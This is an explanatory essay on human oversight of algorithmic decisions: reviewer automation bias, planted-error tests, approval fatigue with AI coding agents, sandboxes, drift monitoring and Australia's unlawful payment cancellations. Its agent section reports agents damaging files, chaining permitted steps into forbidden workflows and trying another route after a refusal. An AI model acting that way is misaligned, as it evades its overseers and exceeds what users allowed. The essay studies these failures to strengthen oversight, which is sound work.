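Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two other ways of prompting people to think in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 participants. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Overall, people using these designs were less likely to accept wrong suggestions than people who were simply shown the suggestion with an explanation. The benefit was greater for those who enjoy demanding mental work. But people gave the worst ratings to the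 designs that worked best, so an agency that lets officers choose their own screen layout would probably end up with a less effective one.

Deciding first can also make people too attached to their own view. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not lengthen the task.

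Showing the software's score only after the officer has recorded her own judgement works well if that judgement is good, and having a colleague settle disagreements between her and the software would help. She may still count the same evidence twice by treating the score as new evidence.

Explanations have had mixed results too. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. When the software recommended the wrong drug and gave a simple explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. The EDPS also cites Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), who found that explanations can reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation makes checking easier.

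These findings are consistent if the value of an explanation depends on whether it helps someone test the answer. "Refused because of irregular income" sounds reasonable but gives the officer nothing to check. If the explanation is instead "Refused because the March payslip shows €2,900", she can open the payslip and, if it shows €1,900, find the mistake in under a minute.

A second reviewer is another common safeguard, known as the *four-eyes principle*. The second person can check the first one's decision or judge the case without knowing it. If each reviewer catches 60% of errors and they work independently, together they catch 84%. But people may relax when they know someone else is also looking. behavioralengineer, in *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop*, cites a study in which pairs of people who got no individual feedback detected fewer failures than people who worked alone.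 If sharing the job reduced each reviewer's catch rate from 60% to below about 37%, the two together would catch fewer errors than one working alone. Keeping their judgements separate and telling both reviewers how they did should make this less likely.

### What can the reviewer do about a mistake?

Poland's job centres show how an override can exist only on paper. Advisers could change the category that the algorithm gave a jobseeker. According to the EDPS, they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to make a change. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

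Gaube and colleagues set out five preconditions for effective oversight, three for noticing a problem and two for acting on it. They are useful for working out why a checkpoint failed, since each failure needs a different repair:

| Precondition | How it could fail at the housing agency |
|---|---|
| The information is available | No record the officer can open shows that the warehouse has closed |
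| She detects it | The new payslip is in the file, but three menus away from the score |
| She interprets it correctly | She sees the payslip and assumes the model has already used it |
| She is able to act | She recognises the error but needs a manager's permission to change the result |
| The intervention is feasible | She has permission, but the refusal letter goes out before she can stop it |

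Retraining the officer might help with the third failure. It would be a waste of her time in the other four.

Officers need to be willing to override the software, as well as able to. An officer has little reason to override if approval takes one click and an override takes a form, a written justification and a conversation with her manager. Agencies need reasons for overrides, but they could also ask for a short reason for some approvals, so that agreeing with the software is not always easier.

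Targets can have the same effect. The EDPS reports that Robodebt's performance targets rewarded the number of debt notices, and that many employees processed notices without proper review. Gaube and colleagues warn more generally against productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs. An agency can still set targets for reviewers, but it should base them on the quality of a sample of their decisions, judged by someone outside the team responsible for the backlog.

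Participants in the workshops by Faas and colleagues also asked for clear responsibilities, insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful part in the work and contact with other reviewers. These requests come from a few small groups who did the task for 20 minutes, so they are weak evidence about what makes a reviewer accurate. But a bored or isolated reviewer is unlikely to stay careful for years. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, writing down everyone's role exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the decision to the other.

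Officers also need to learn how their decisions turned out. The agency could send each officer the results of appeals and the random second reviews of her decisions. It should also train new officers on examples of the software's failures, a practice the EDPS says can reduce automation bias. An officer who keeps seeing the same mistake needs a named person to report it to, and that person needs the authority to pause that type of decision.

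### Testing the checkpoint with planted errors

Even with all these conditions in place, the officers may still miss most errors. An agency can check by planting errors for them to find. Airport security does this with Threat Image Projection, software that occasionally adds a fictional weapon or other threat to a bag's X-ray image. The screener learns at once whether she caught it. The EDPS recommends such tests to keep reviewers attentive, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends them to measure whether human oversight works.

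Suppose the national agency adds 80 wrong decisions to its 4,000 referrals each week. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each takes about 27 hours, less than one reviewer's working week. If reviewers catch 48 of the 80, their true catch rate is probably between 49% and 70%.

The agency also needs to know how often reviewers reverse decisions that were right, so it should add some cases in which it has already confirmed that the decision was right. Suppose the reviewers catch 60% of errors and reverse 5% of right decisions, and the model is wrong in 30% of referred cases. The reviewers would then get 15.5% of referred cases wrong, and an agency that had assumed a 10% error rate for them should lower its referral threshold from 88% to 82.5%.

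Errors planted to test reviewers have to resemble real ones. Reviewers might spot every payslip with an extra zero and still miss the plausible figures that do most of the harm. The agency can build better tests from mistakes found on appeal. It also has to make sure a planted refusal never reaches a real claimant.

Zerilli and colleagues regard such tests as promising but point out that they keep reviewers alert by secretly making a reliable system less reliable, so that reviewers meet more errors. If the agency tests reviewers for one month a year, the result may be a poor guide to their performance in the other eleven. Reviewers should know that tests take place, and the agency should treat a low score first as a sign that the checkpoint needs more time, better information or fewer cases. If the score stays low after these changes, the agency should stop telling claimants that a person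 checks their decisions.

### When an AI agent takes many steps

An *AI agent* is a system, usually built on a language model, that works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and sending messages. The usual safeguard is to pause it before risky steps and ask a person for approval. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), careful approval would require the person to judge each step as an expert would, foresee side effects, and keep track of the agent's goal, plan and past actions. In practice, people click "approve" again and again and stop paying attention.

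Most of the evidence comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a company announcement from August 2026, reports that users of the programming agent Claude Code approve 97% of its requests. This figure alone does little to show that users are careless, since most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too.

A test described by Hyrax, a developer blog, is more informative. Anthropic's testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a separate program that screened the same commands, blocked 937 (89%) and let 116 through. Anthropic has since made this automatic screening the default for most of its subscribers. It has a commercial interest in agents that work without interruption, so an independent test would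 be welcome, but the gap between the testers and the classifier is too large to dismiss.

Field data suggest a similar decline in attention. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by AI agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed noticeably over time, the rate rose for 65%. A rise could mean that the agents had earned more trust, but reviewers also put less effort into their comments, which the researchers take as a sign of habit. They recommend rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals.

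Sending a reviewer more requests can therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* describes a hypothetical reviewer who gets five requests and reads each carefully, and another who gets hundreds and, out of habit, approves a malicious one near the end. In the referral rule, the reviewer's error rate *h* rises with the number of cases she receives, so each extra referral makes her review of the others less reliable.

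Approval requests are often hard to judge, even for an attentive user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed the command but not its effects. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking installation script also approves whatever code the script contains.

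A series of harmless-looking steps can also add up to something forbidden. Suppose the housing agency's agent looks up the warehouse worker's employer, finds an email address and emails to ask for a missing payslip. The officer may approve each step and realise only later that the agency has told the employer about a confidential benefit claim.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested screens that warn reviewers when approving an action would complete a forbidden workflow. An automatic gate, which blocked actions it could determine were forbidden, cut unsafe effects by roughly 40 percentage points without any human input. The researchers suggest sending people the cases the gate cannot settle, with a statement of what evidence is missing. The warnings did not help when the harm depended on several intermediate steps. Only 20 volunteers used each screen. Half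 of the proposals they saw were malicious, so professional reviewers who seldom see an attack might do worse.

Asking users to write standing rules has been less successful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people could decide in advance which actions an agent should always, never or only sometimes take without asking. This blocked fewer excessive actions than case-by-case approval did. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, users had approved 133 when the agent asked. Their rules had mostly postponed the decision until the agent asked, when they were inclined to say yes.

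Limiting what an agent can access depends less on human attention. If a benefits agency's agent cannot open other claimants' files, for example, no officer has to stop it from doing so. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a *sandbox*, an isolated environment in which the agent cannot do dangerous things, as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new ability. That work is probably worthwhile for an agency that repeats the same few tasks thousands of times.

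Checkpoints can let people spend their attention on fewer, larger decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the major agent platforms are moving beyond approving or rejecting single actions. They let people review a plan before the agent starts, change a proposed action or redirect the agent midway, and they flag irreversible actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also recommends showing whether an action can be undone. It adds that an agent may try another route after a refusal, so people need a way to reject the agent's aim as well as the individual step.

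Using a second AI system as the reviewer also has limits. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes an engineer at a financial technology company who has one agent read another's code and then checks the findings. This saves time, but a person who checks only what the agent found may miss what it overlooked. The company's records show a single human approval whether the engineer read all the code or checked only the findings, so an auditor could not tell how much a person had read.

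At the housing agency, the agent could read the claimant's file freely but no one else's. An officer would approve its plan at the start and could halt it at any time. The agent would also have to stop before contacting an employer or sending a refusal. There is some evidence that people use these powers. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single requests. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer steps individually but interrupt the agent more often. However, programmers may reject a plan simply because they want a different program, and no comparable test with planted errors has yet shown how many harmful plans people catch.

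## Why are algorithms put into use and then left unwatched?

A benefits agency's software can pass every test at launch and still cause harm three years later, because it keeps making decisions the same way after the claimants, the economy or the law have changed. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three workshops held by the American standards agency NIST. It reports that evaluations before release are now common, but that methods for monitoring systems in use are at an early stage and the field still lacks settled terms.

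### What changes while the software stays the same

Drift takes two forms. In *data drift*, the mix of cases changes. Suppose that 8,000 of the housing agency's 9,000 eligible claimants have steady wages and 1,000 work shifts. The model wrongly refuses 3% of the first group and 16% of the second, or 400 people a month in total. Then two large warehouses open, and now 6,000 claimants have steady wages and 3,000 work shifts. The model's error rate for each group is unchanged, but it now wrongly refuses 660 people a month.

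In *concept drift*, the relation between the features of a case and the right outcome changes. Suppose 200 claimants a month have two employers in their payroll records, and the model refuses them all. When the agency trained the model, half of these claimants had hidden one of the jobs and were ineligible. Since then local employers have cut hours, and many people hold two part-time jobs and declare both. If only 20 of the 200 are now ineligible, wrongful refusals in this group rise from 100 to 180 a month. A supervisor could notice the data drift by counting shift workers, but she would see nothing unusual here, because the numbers of claims and refusals have not changed.

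A new law can change the right answer for thousands of cases overnight. Public values change more slowly, but they can also change which threshold is best. The agency's threshold of 60 does the least harm of its options if a wrongful refusal is between about 0.29 and 0.83 times as bad as a wrongful payment. If the elected council decides after a winter of evictions that a wrongful refusal is twice as bad as a wrongful payment, the threshold should be 80, even though the model's error rates haven't changed.

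People also adapt to the system. Colombia used a score based on a household survey to decide who could receive social benefits. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), by Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover, found that scores began to cluster just below the eligibility cut-off after local officials learned the formula in 1997. The formula was still calculating scores correctly, but from survey answers that were now sometimes false.

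### A law that never reached the software

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF) went wrong because nobody updated its software after Parliament changed the law. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reconstructs how this happened. The TCF contains no trained model, so drift in a model's predictions could not have been the cause.

Since 2018 Australia has used the Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF) to penalise unemployed people who miss compulsory tasks, such as job searches and appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy. Contracted employment service providers record a demerit when someone misses a task without a valid reason. After five demerits, Services Australia, which pays benefits, assesses whether the person can meet their obligations. If so, they enter the "Penalty Zone", where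 the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs them one week's payment and the second costs two. After the third, their payment is cancelled, and they must wait four weeks and apply again.

Until April 2022, the law required officials to impose the penalty if they found no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to decide whether the penalty was appropriate in the person's circumstances. The government gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

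In practice nothing changed. An officer at Services Australia considered the excuse and, if she rejected it, recorded a failure. The software then cancelled the payment at once, without giving her an opportunity to decide against cancellation, and officers did not consider that question on their own initiative. The TCF therefore had real human review, but only of the excuse, which was the question to be decided under the old law.

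DEWR believed that the amendment merely brought the law into line with existing practice. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew the cancellations were automatic, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the amendment. The lawyers told the Ombudsman that the amendment was never designed to support automated decisions. Services Australia asked about the change of wording in April 2021, a year before it took effect, and described a meeting as "critically important". After the meeting, DEWR repeated that it did not intend to change any processes, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

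Both organisations checked the system's work, but against the wrong standard. DEWR tested whether the software followed the department's business rules, and the Ombudsman found no assurance that these tests compared the software with the law. Services Australia's quality checkers looked for decisions that legislation did not support, but they too assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful, so they had no reason to flag automatic cancellations. More frequent checks of the same kind would have given the same reassuring results.

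Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on another matter. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have acted as soon as it heard of the risk, but concluded that by March it knew enough to stop. In his view, continuing the cancellations passed the risk of error to job seekers. DEWR did not brief his office until late November, and it first acknowledged the problem publicly in a note released with that month's statistics.

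Stopping the software was also difficult. In September 2024 DEWR paused another type of cancellation, for people who had not re-established contact with employment services within four weeks, but the system went on to cancel the payments of 45 more people.

### Who was harmed, and what they got back

The 985 unlawful decisions under the 2022 amendment affected 964 people. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), 46% of them were First Nations people, who made up about 16% of those using the employment service. About a quarter had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. Unemployment payments leave most recipients below the poverty line, so few would have had the savings to cover four weeks without a payment.

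DEWR began to contact these people in June 2025. It decided to compensate them only if an official using the discretion lawfully would not have cancelled their payments. By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of about A$873,000, or about A$1,450 each on average. People who wanted more, for example because they had borrowed money to get by, had to make a separate claim.

The Ombudsman found it unfair for the government to expect people to produce evidence of what they had lost up to three years earlier, when it had made the mistake and taken years to admit it. DEWR had not told them in its first letter when the cancellation happened. He also found a letter from February 2025 in which Services Australia warned a job seeker that her next failure might lead to cancellation, although DEWR had paused such cancellations in July 2024.

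In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025), DEWR accepted the recommendations addressed to it. In his August 2026 statement as head of DEWR, *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Simon Duggan said that the cancellations for persistent failures would remain paused until safeguards were in place, including human involvement in key parts of the process. He expected this in the first quarter of 2027. DEWR began inviting further compensation claims in October 2026, and on 26 October it resumed using two other powers, including cancellation for failing to re-establish contact.

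That second power accounts for more cases. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations that were unlawfully operated* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) states that the government cancelled more than 80,000 payments under these rules in a single year before the pause. The centre and four other groups, all members of DEWR's reference group on the TCF, objected that their questions about the resumption had gone unanswered. The 2022 Act also required the head of DEWR to establish a Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards covering matters such as bias, transparency and natural justice, but the framework was still a draft more than four years later.

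### Two tools that spread before anyone tested them properly

Zerilli and colleagues argued that people stop checking reliable machines. They discuss a tool that courts in Washington, D.C. began using in 2004 to assess whether young defendants were likely to become violent. A defence team first challenged it about 14 years later. The lawyers found that nobody had properly validated it, and the judge refused to rely on it in that case. Many judges and lawyers must have seen its results in the meantime, and each may have taken its long use as a sign that somebody else had tested it.

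Hospitals had a similar experience with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic patient records, offered the model with its software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. At the threshold they examined, it raised an alert for 18% of patients, and about one alert in eight was correct. It missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis.

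Wong and colleagues also measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without. Guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the Michigan researchers found 63%. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. Even if that is right, a hospital could learn little from the published accuracy about how the model would perform on its own wards.

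The alerts then became worse when Covid-19 arrived, because many patients had fevers unrelated to bacterial sepsis. This was both data drift, because the patients were different, and concept drift, because a fever now often had a different cause. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020 after they became unreliable.

Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. In 2024 another Michigan team, led by Fahad Kamran, found that part of the original model's apparent success came from picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the team counted its scores from the whole hospital stay, but only 53% of the time when they used scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

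The sepsis model and the Washington tool probably had their main weaknesses from the start. Monitoring for changes would not have revealed them, because there was no sound initial measurement to compare later results with.

### Which explanations have evidence behind them?

Writers on automation give several reasons why organisations neglect their systems. The evidence for these reasons is uneven, and most of it comes from the TCF.

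A common explanation is that project money ends at launch. DEWR's *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework*, which the consulting firm Deloitte carried out, found that the framework had no dedicated budget for maintaining its core functions. Programmers made urgent repairs by writing exceptions directly into the code, and over the years these grew to thousands of lines that duplicated or contradicted each other. But Deloitte wrote that a lack of money did not fully explain the system's condition.

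Deloitte also found that nobody was responsible from end to end for the combined effect of changes in policy and software. This is the best-supported explanation. DEWR told the Ombudsman that its governance was fragmented across legal, policy and operational teams, and his account of the two teams' mistaken assumptions shows the effect in practice. The budget finding rests on Deloitte alone, and its work should be read with some caution. Deloitte (2025) apologised to DEWR for the quality of a longer report on the same system, and DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) notes further corrections in February 2026.

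The two investigations also disagree about an earlier fault, in which two software errors kept 1,165 job seekers in the Penalty Zone for too long. Deloitte describes the errors as undetected from 2018 until July 2023. According to the Ombudsman's timeline, DEWR's IT staff identified one in April 2020 and the other in June 2021, but DEWR did not release the fixes until August and September 2023. If the Ombudsman is right, lack of attention only partly explains why the errors lasted, because DEWR took more than three years to correct the first one after its staff had found it.

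One plausible reason algorithms go unwatched is that the people they harm seldom complain. The figures on First Nations people and vulnerability are consistent with this, but they show only who lost payments, not how many of them complained or why the others did not. Services Australia's letters may have been a bigger obstacle to complaints. They did not explain its penalty decisions adequately, so job seekers had little chance of discovering that the law required an official to consider their circumstances. Advocacy groups, however, had warned about automation in the TCF from the beginning. The Ombudsman suggests that the stigma attached to unemployed people may have contributed to weak oversight, which is a reasonable suspicion but hard to test.

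The sepsis model partly supports the idea that suppliers hold the information a customer needs. Epic owned the model's inner workings, and independent researchers published their test only after the model was in wide use. Experts at the NIST workshops also told Rao and colleagues that organisations share too little about data, model components and incidents. Yet the Michigan researchers found the problem using only the model's scores and their own patients' records. A hospital with enough analysts could have done the same, so secrecy was an obstacle but does not fully excuse the failure to check the model.

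Two other explanations are mostly guesswork. One is that staff who understand the old process leave, and their successors may not know what the software replaced. The Australian government reorganised the responsible department in July 2022, less than three months after the new law took effect, but the Ombudsman does not blame the reorganisation, and the crucial misunderstandings came earlier. The other is that good early results may discourage checking. Individual reviewers relax when a machine proves reliable, and the managers who decide what to fund may well relax too, but there is no direct evidence of this in these cases.

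Incentives probably connect several of these causes. A manager who launches a system can report a saving within the year, but if she looks for errors in it, she may find a reason to stop payments to a supplier, apologise to the public and compensate thousands of people. If she doesn't look, claimants bear most of the harm. DEWR's ten months of hesitation show how strong these incentives can be even after somebody has pointed out the error.

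### How common is neglect?

Investigations of this kind start from failures, so they miss unwatched systems that happen to work well and cannot show what share of systems organisations neglect. There is no reliable count of neglected systems across governments or industries, partly because many do not keep a full list of the systems they use.

American hospitals are among the few organisations that researchers have surveyed. In a 2023 survey analysed by Paige Nong and colleagues in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), 65% of hospitals reported using predictive models. Of these, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked a model for bias. In a 2024 survey by the federal office for health information technology, about four in five hospitals with predictive AI reported some evaluation or monitoring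 after launch.

The later figure is encouraging, but the hospitals reported on themselves, and a single check after launch may count the same as monthly checks. Hospitals also employ statisticians and answer to several regulators, so the average benefits office or recruitment firm probably does no better.

### When leaving a system alone is reasonable

Some simple rules last for decades. In 1952 the anaesthetist Virginia Apgar devised a score for newborn babies that gives 0 to 2 points for each of five signs, such as heart rate and breathing. Almost 50 years later, Brian Casey and colleagues tested it on about 150,000 births at a Texas hospital in *The Continuing Value of the Apgar Score for the Assessment of Newborn Infants* (2001). Among babies born at term, 244 in 1,000 of those with the lowest scores died within four weeks, compared with 0.2 in 1,000 of those with high scores. The score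 still worked because it relies on physical signs of a newborn's condition, which change far less over the decades than wages, laws or fraud.

Changing a system can also introduce errors. When DEWR repaired the errors that had kept people in the Penalty Zone, the repairs created a new error that led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people. According to the Ombudsman, one of the original errors had followed a change of policy. Suppose each update to a system has a 5% chance of introducing a serious error. An agency that updates once a year has a 5% chance of introducing at least one that year, while an agency that updates every month has a chance of about 46%. An agency with poor tests may therefore do less harm by leaving a slightly outdated model in place than by retraining it constantly.

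This argument supports changing a system rarely, but not leaving it unchecked. Doctors can trust the Apgar score after half a century because researchers compared it with what happened to the babies. The TCF's automatic cancellation also stayed the same for years, even though the law it was meant to apply had changed. A lawyer could have found the error in April 2022 by comparing the amended section with a description of what the software did.

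## What does continuous oversight consist of?

Continuous oversight requires an agency to repeat the same steps, from measuring results to acting on them, for as long as its system runs. *Rethinking the Loop* (2025), a guide by the American advocacy group CDT to overseeing AI in public benefits, counts the power to change, suspend or end a system's use as part of oversight.

### The monitoring cycle

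The cycle begins before launch with a baseline, which records how often the system and its reviewers are wrong, how long claims take, and how results differ between groups. The baseline should also cover the process the system will replace. A baseline for Epic's sepsis model would have shown hospitals how it performed on their own patients before they relied on it.

Once the system is running, the agency logs every decision. A useful log records the data the software used, the version of the model, the threshold, the output, any override and the officer's reason for it. Staff can use it to reconstruct a decision months later and find everyone affected by a fault.

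Each month the agency draws a random sample of cases that includes both refusals and payments. Someone outside the team that runs the system decides them again without seeing the original result. The reviewer should gather new evidence where possible, because rereading the same payroll data may only repeat the model's mistake. Analysts then compare the error rates with the baseline and across groups, for whichever values the agency has chosen to measure.

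The agency has to set its limits before the results arrive. Otherwise, a manager who sees an error rate of 8% can decide that 8% is acceptable. The agency also has to name the person who must respond, and by when. That person might start by examining more cases, or might suspend one type of decision or the whole system. To make suspension workable, the agency needs a fallback, such as officers who can still process claims by hand, and it has to test that the off switch works. DEWR's software cancelled 45 more payments after the department had ordered a pause.

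Repair means correcting the software and reopening the decisions the fault affected. The agency then records a new baseline for the changed system. It should decide early what would make it retire the system and, after retiring it, should keep the logs for as long as people can challenge old decisions.

American unemployment insurance has used much of this cycle for decades. Every week, states draw random samples of payments and refusals, and investigators work out again what each claimant should have received. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* explains that they check the facts with claimants, employers and others, and record what caused each error and who was responsible. The method is the same whether a person or software made the original decision.

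In *Workers Denied*, O'Rourke (2025) used the results to show that states make different kinds of errors. In 2023, about 11% of refusals for insufficient earnings were improper nationally, compared with 26% in California and 35% in Georgia. Almost all of these errors in Georgia involved incorrect wage figures. In California, nearly three quarters came from mishandling a rule about counting more recent wages, though these errors did not change the outcome. A single error rate for each state would not have shown this difference, and better wage records would help claimants more in Georgia than in California.

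### When should an alarm sound?

Suppose a national benefits agency has a baseline error rate of 5%, and independent staff re-decide 400 random cases a month. The error rate they find will vary by chance from month to month even if nothing has changed. The *standard error*, which measures the typical size of this variation, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the baseline rate and *n* is the number of cases. Here it is about 1.1 percentage points.

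A common practice in quality control is to put the alarm three standard errors from the baseline. University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives the formula:

upper limit = *p* + 3√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

This puts the agency's limit at about 8.3%. If the true error rate then rises to 8%, the system is making 60% more mistakes than before, but the alarm will sound in only about 42% of months. There is roughly a one-in-five chance that it will stay silent for three months in a row. The agency can improve its chances by sampling more cases or by lowering the limit:

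| Cases re-decided a month | Limit | Chance of an alarm in a month if the rate is 8% | Chance of a false alarm in a month if it is still 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 8.3% (three standard errors) | 42% | 0.1% |
| 400 | 7.2% (two standard errors) | 73% | 2.3% |
| 1,600 | 6.6% (three standard errors) | 98% | 0.1% |

(These percentages come from the normal approximation, so the exact ones differ slightly.)

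Even a false-alarm rate of 2.3% gives an agency that tracks 20 independent measures a 37% chance of at least one false alarm each month. Staff who keep investigating false alarms will eventually stop investigating. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes a trade-off between false alarms, delay, the budget for establishing right answers, and detail about subgroups. One compromise is to use both limits. A result above 7.2% would oblige the agency to re-decide more cases immediately, and a result above 8.3% would oblige it to suspend the decisions concerned unless the responsible official can explain the rise.

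Increases in error rates are harder to detect in small groups. If 20 of the 400 cases involve self-employed claimants, an error rate of 5% means one error a month on average, and it takes four errors in a month to cross the three-standard-error limit. If their error rate tripled to 15%, the count would cross that limit in only about 35% of months. Re-deciding 200 of their cases each month would raise that to about 98%, but the agency would then have to weight its results to keep these claimants from distorting the overall error rate.

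Even a year of data may not be enough to estimate an error rate precisely. In an example report for a fictional state, the U.S. Department of Labor shows an improper refusal rate of 11.55%, based on 128 cases from one year. The margin of error is 5.95 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be 6% or 17%.

### Errors that leave no trace

An agency can count an error only if it learns the right answer. It might discover a wrongful payment from next year's tax records, but it may never discover a wrongful refusal, because it has no reason to keep collecting information about someone it does not pay.

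At a threshold of 60, the fictional housing agency pays 9,050 claims a month, 450 of them wrongly. If its investigators examine only paid claims, they will report an error rate of 5%. If a manager then lowers the threshold to 40, the agency will pay 8,150 claims, 250 of them wrongly, and the reported rate will fall to about 3%. But wrongful refusals will rise from 400 to 1,100, and total errors from 850 to 1,350.

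Acting on a prediction can also remove the evidence for it. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) gives the example of a medical warning that leads to treatment. If the treatment prevents the illness, the correct warning looks like a false alarm.

Investigating refusals recovers some of the missing information. According to O'Rourke, between 9% and 19% of American refusals of unemployment benefit over ten years were improper. But in the 2024 figures, investigators completed between 41% and 56% of refusal cases, depending on the type, without interviewing the claimant, compared with 19% of payment cases.

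*Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho, 2020) proposes *prospective benchmarking*, in which an agency reserves a random set of cases for officials to decide by hand. If the officials cannot see the algorithm's output, the agency can continually compare their decisions with the software's, and the officials stay in practice. The officials will make mistakes and disagree with each other, so a difference between their decisions and the software's is a reason to examine those cases rather than proof that the software is wrong.

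An override rate is much easier to collect but easy to misread. Suppose software gets 100 of every 1,000 cases wrong, and reviewers catch 60 of these errors and overturn nothing else. If overrides then fall from 60 to 30 per 1,000 cases, the software may have improved to 50 errors while reviewers still catch 60% of them, which leaves 20 uncaught. Or the software may still make 100 errors while reviewers check less closely and catch only 30%, which leaves 70 uncaught. The override log is the same in both situations, but the agency can tell them apart by re-deciding a sample of cases or by planting errors for reviewers to find.

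### What practitioners told NIST

The most detailed account of these difficulties is the report by Rao and colleagues, which NIST published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on workshops in April and May 2025 with 33 experts from federal agencies, 26 from outside government and 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements, and excerpts from the literature, into six categories of monitoring:

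| Category | What it covers | Possible example at the housing agency |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The rate of wrongful refusals |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Claims stuck after a server failure |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Whether officers understand the risk score |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Forged payslips designed to lower a score |
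| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Refusals under a rule that has changed |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Evictions after refusals |

Participants wanted trusted standards for monitoring methods and guidance on how far a result may depart from the baseline before someone has to act. They lacked reliable correct answers to compare outputs with, and often could not examine how products they had bought worked. Some did not know what to do when they found an anomaly. They also disagreed about how often to measure, and one asked whether "continuous" really means continuous.

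For a benefits agency, a monthly sample is probably continuous enough if events such as a new law, a new version of the model or a sudden rise in unemployment trigger an extra check. For the Targeted Compliance Framework, one check in April 2022, when the law changed, would have been more useful than a dashboard that updated every hour.

Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors, which made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature. This is plausible, but the workshop counts reflect what invited participants chose to mention. The report did not test any monitoring method and concentrates on generative AI, though its points about baselines and missing answers apply equally to a simple scoring model. In *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, the lawyer Gauci (2026) concludes that EU law requires monitoring, but nobody has yet validated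 the methods for it.

### Audits, incident reports, complaints and expiry dates

Regular measurement can miss a fault that nobody thought to measure, so agencies also need other sources of information.

An *audit* examines a system at a particular time against a stated standard, and an outside auditor can ask questions that the agency has avoided. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit published *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* and found that six of the nine did not meet basic requirements. It had first tested its audit framework on three algorithms, according to INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*. Few auditors have both this kind of legal authority and a published framework. The DRCF, a forum of British regulators, reported in 2022 that anyone could sell algorithm audits without proof of quality, except in fields such as health and aviation.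 German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* notes that "audit" can mean anything from a self-assessment to a rigorous independent review. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) warns that without agreed methods, auditors may give false assurance. An audit can also apply the wrong standard, as DEWR's own tests did.

Incident reports describe specific failures and can warn other organisations that use the same product. But Rao and colleagues found that incident databases use different criteria, that cases that reach the news are overrepresented, and that companies have little incentive to disclose their own failures. Reports also work better for dramatic events than for small, widespread harms. If a model underpays 10,000 people by €5 a week, perhaps none of them will recognise it as an incident.

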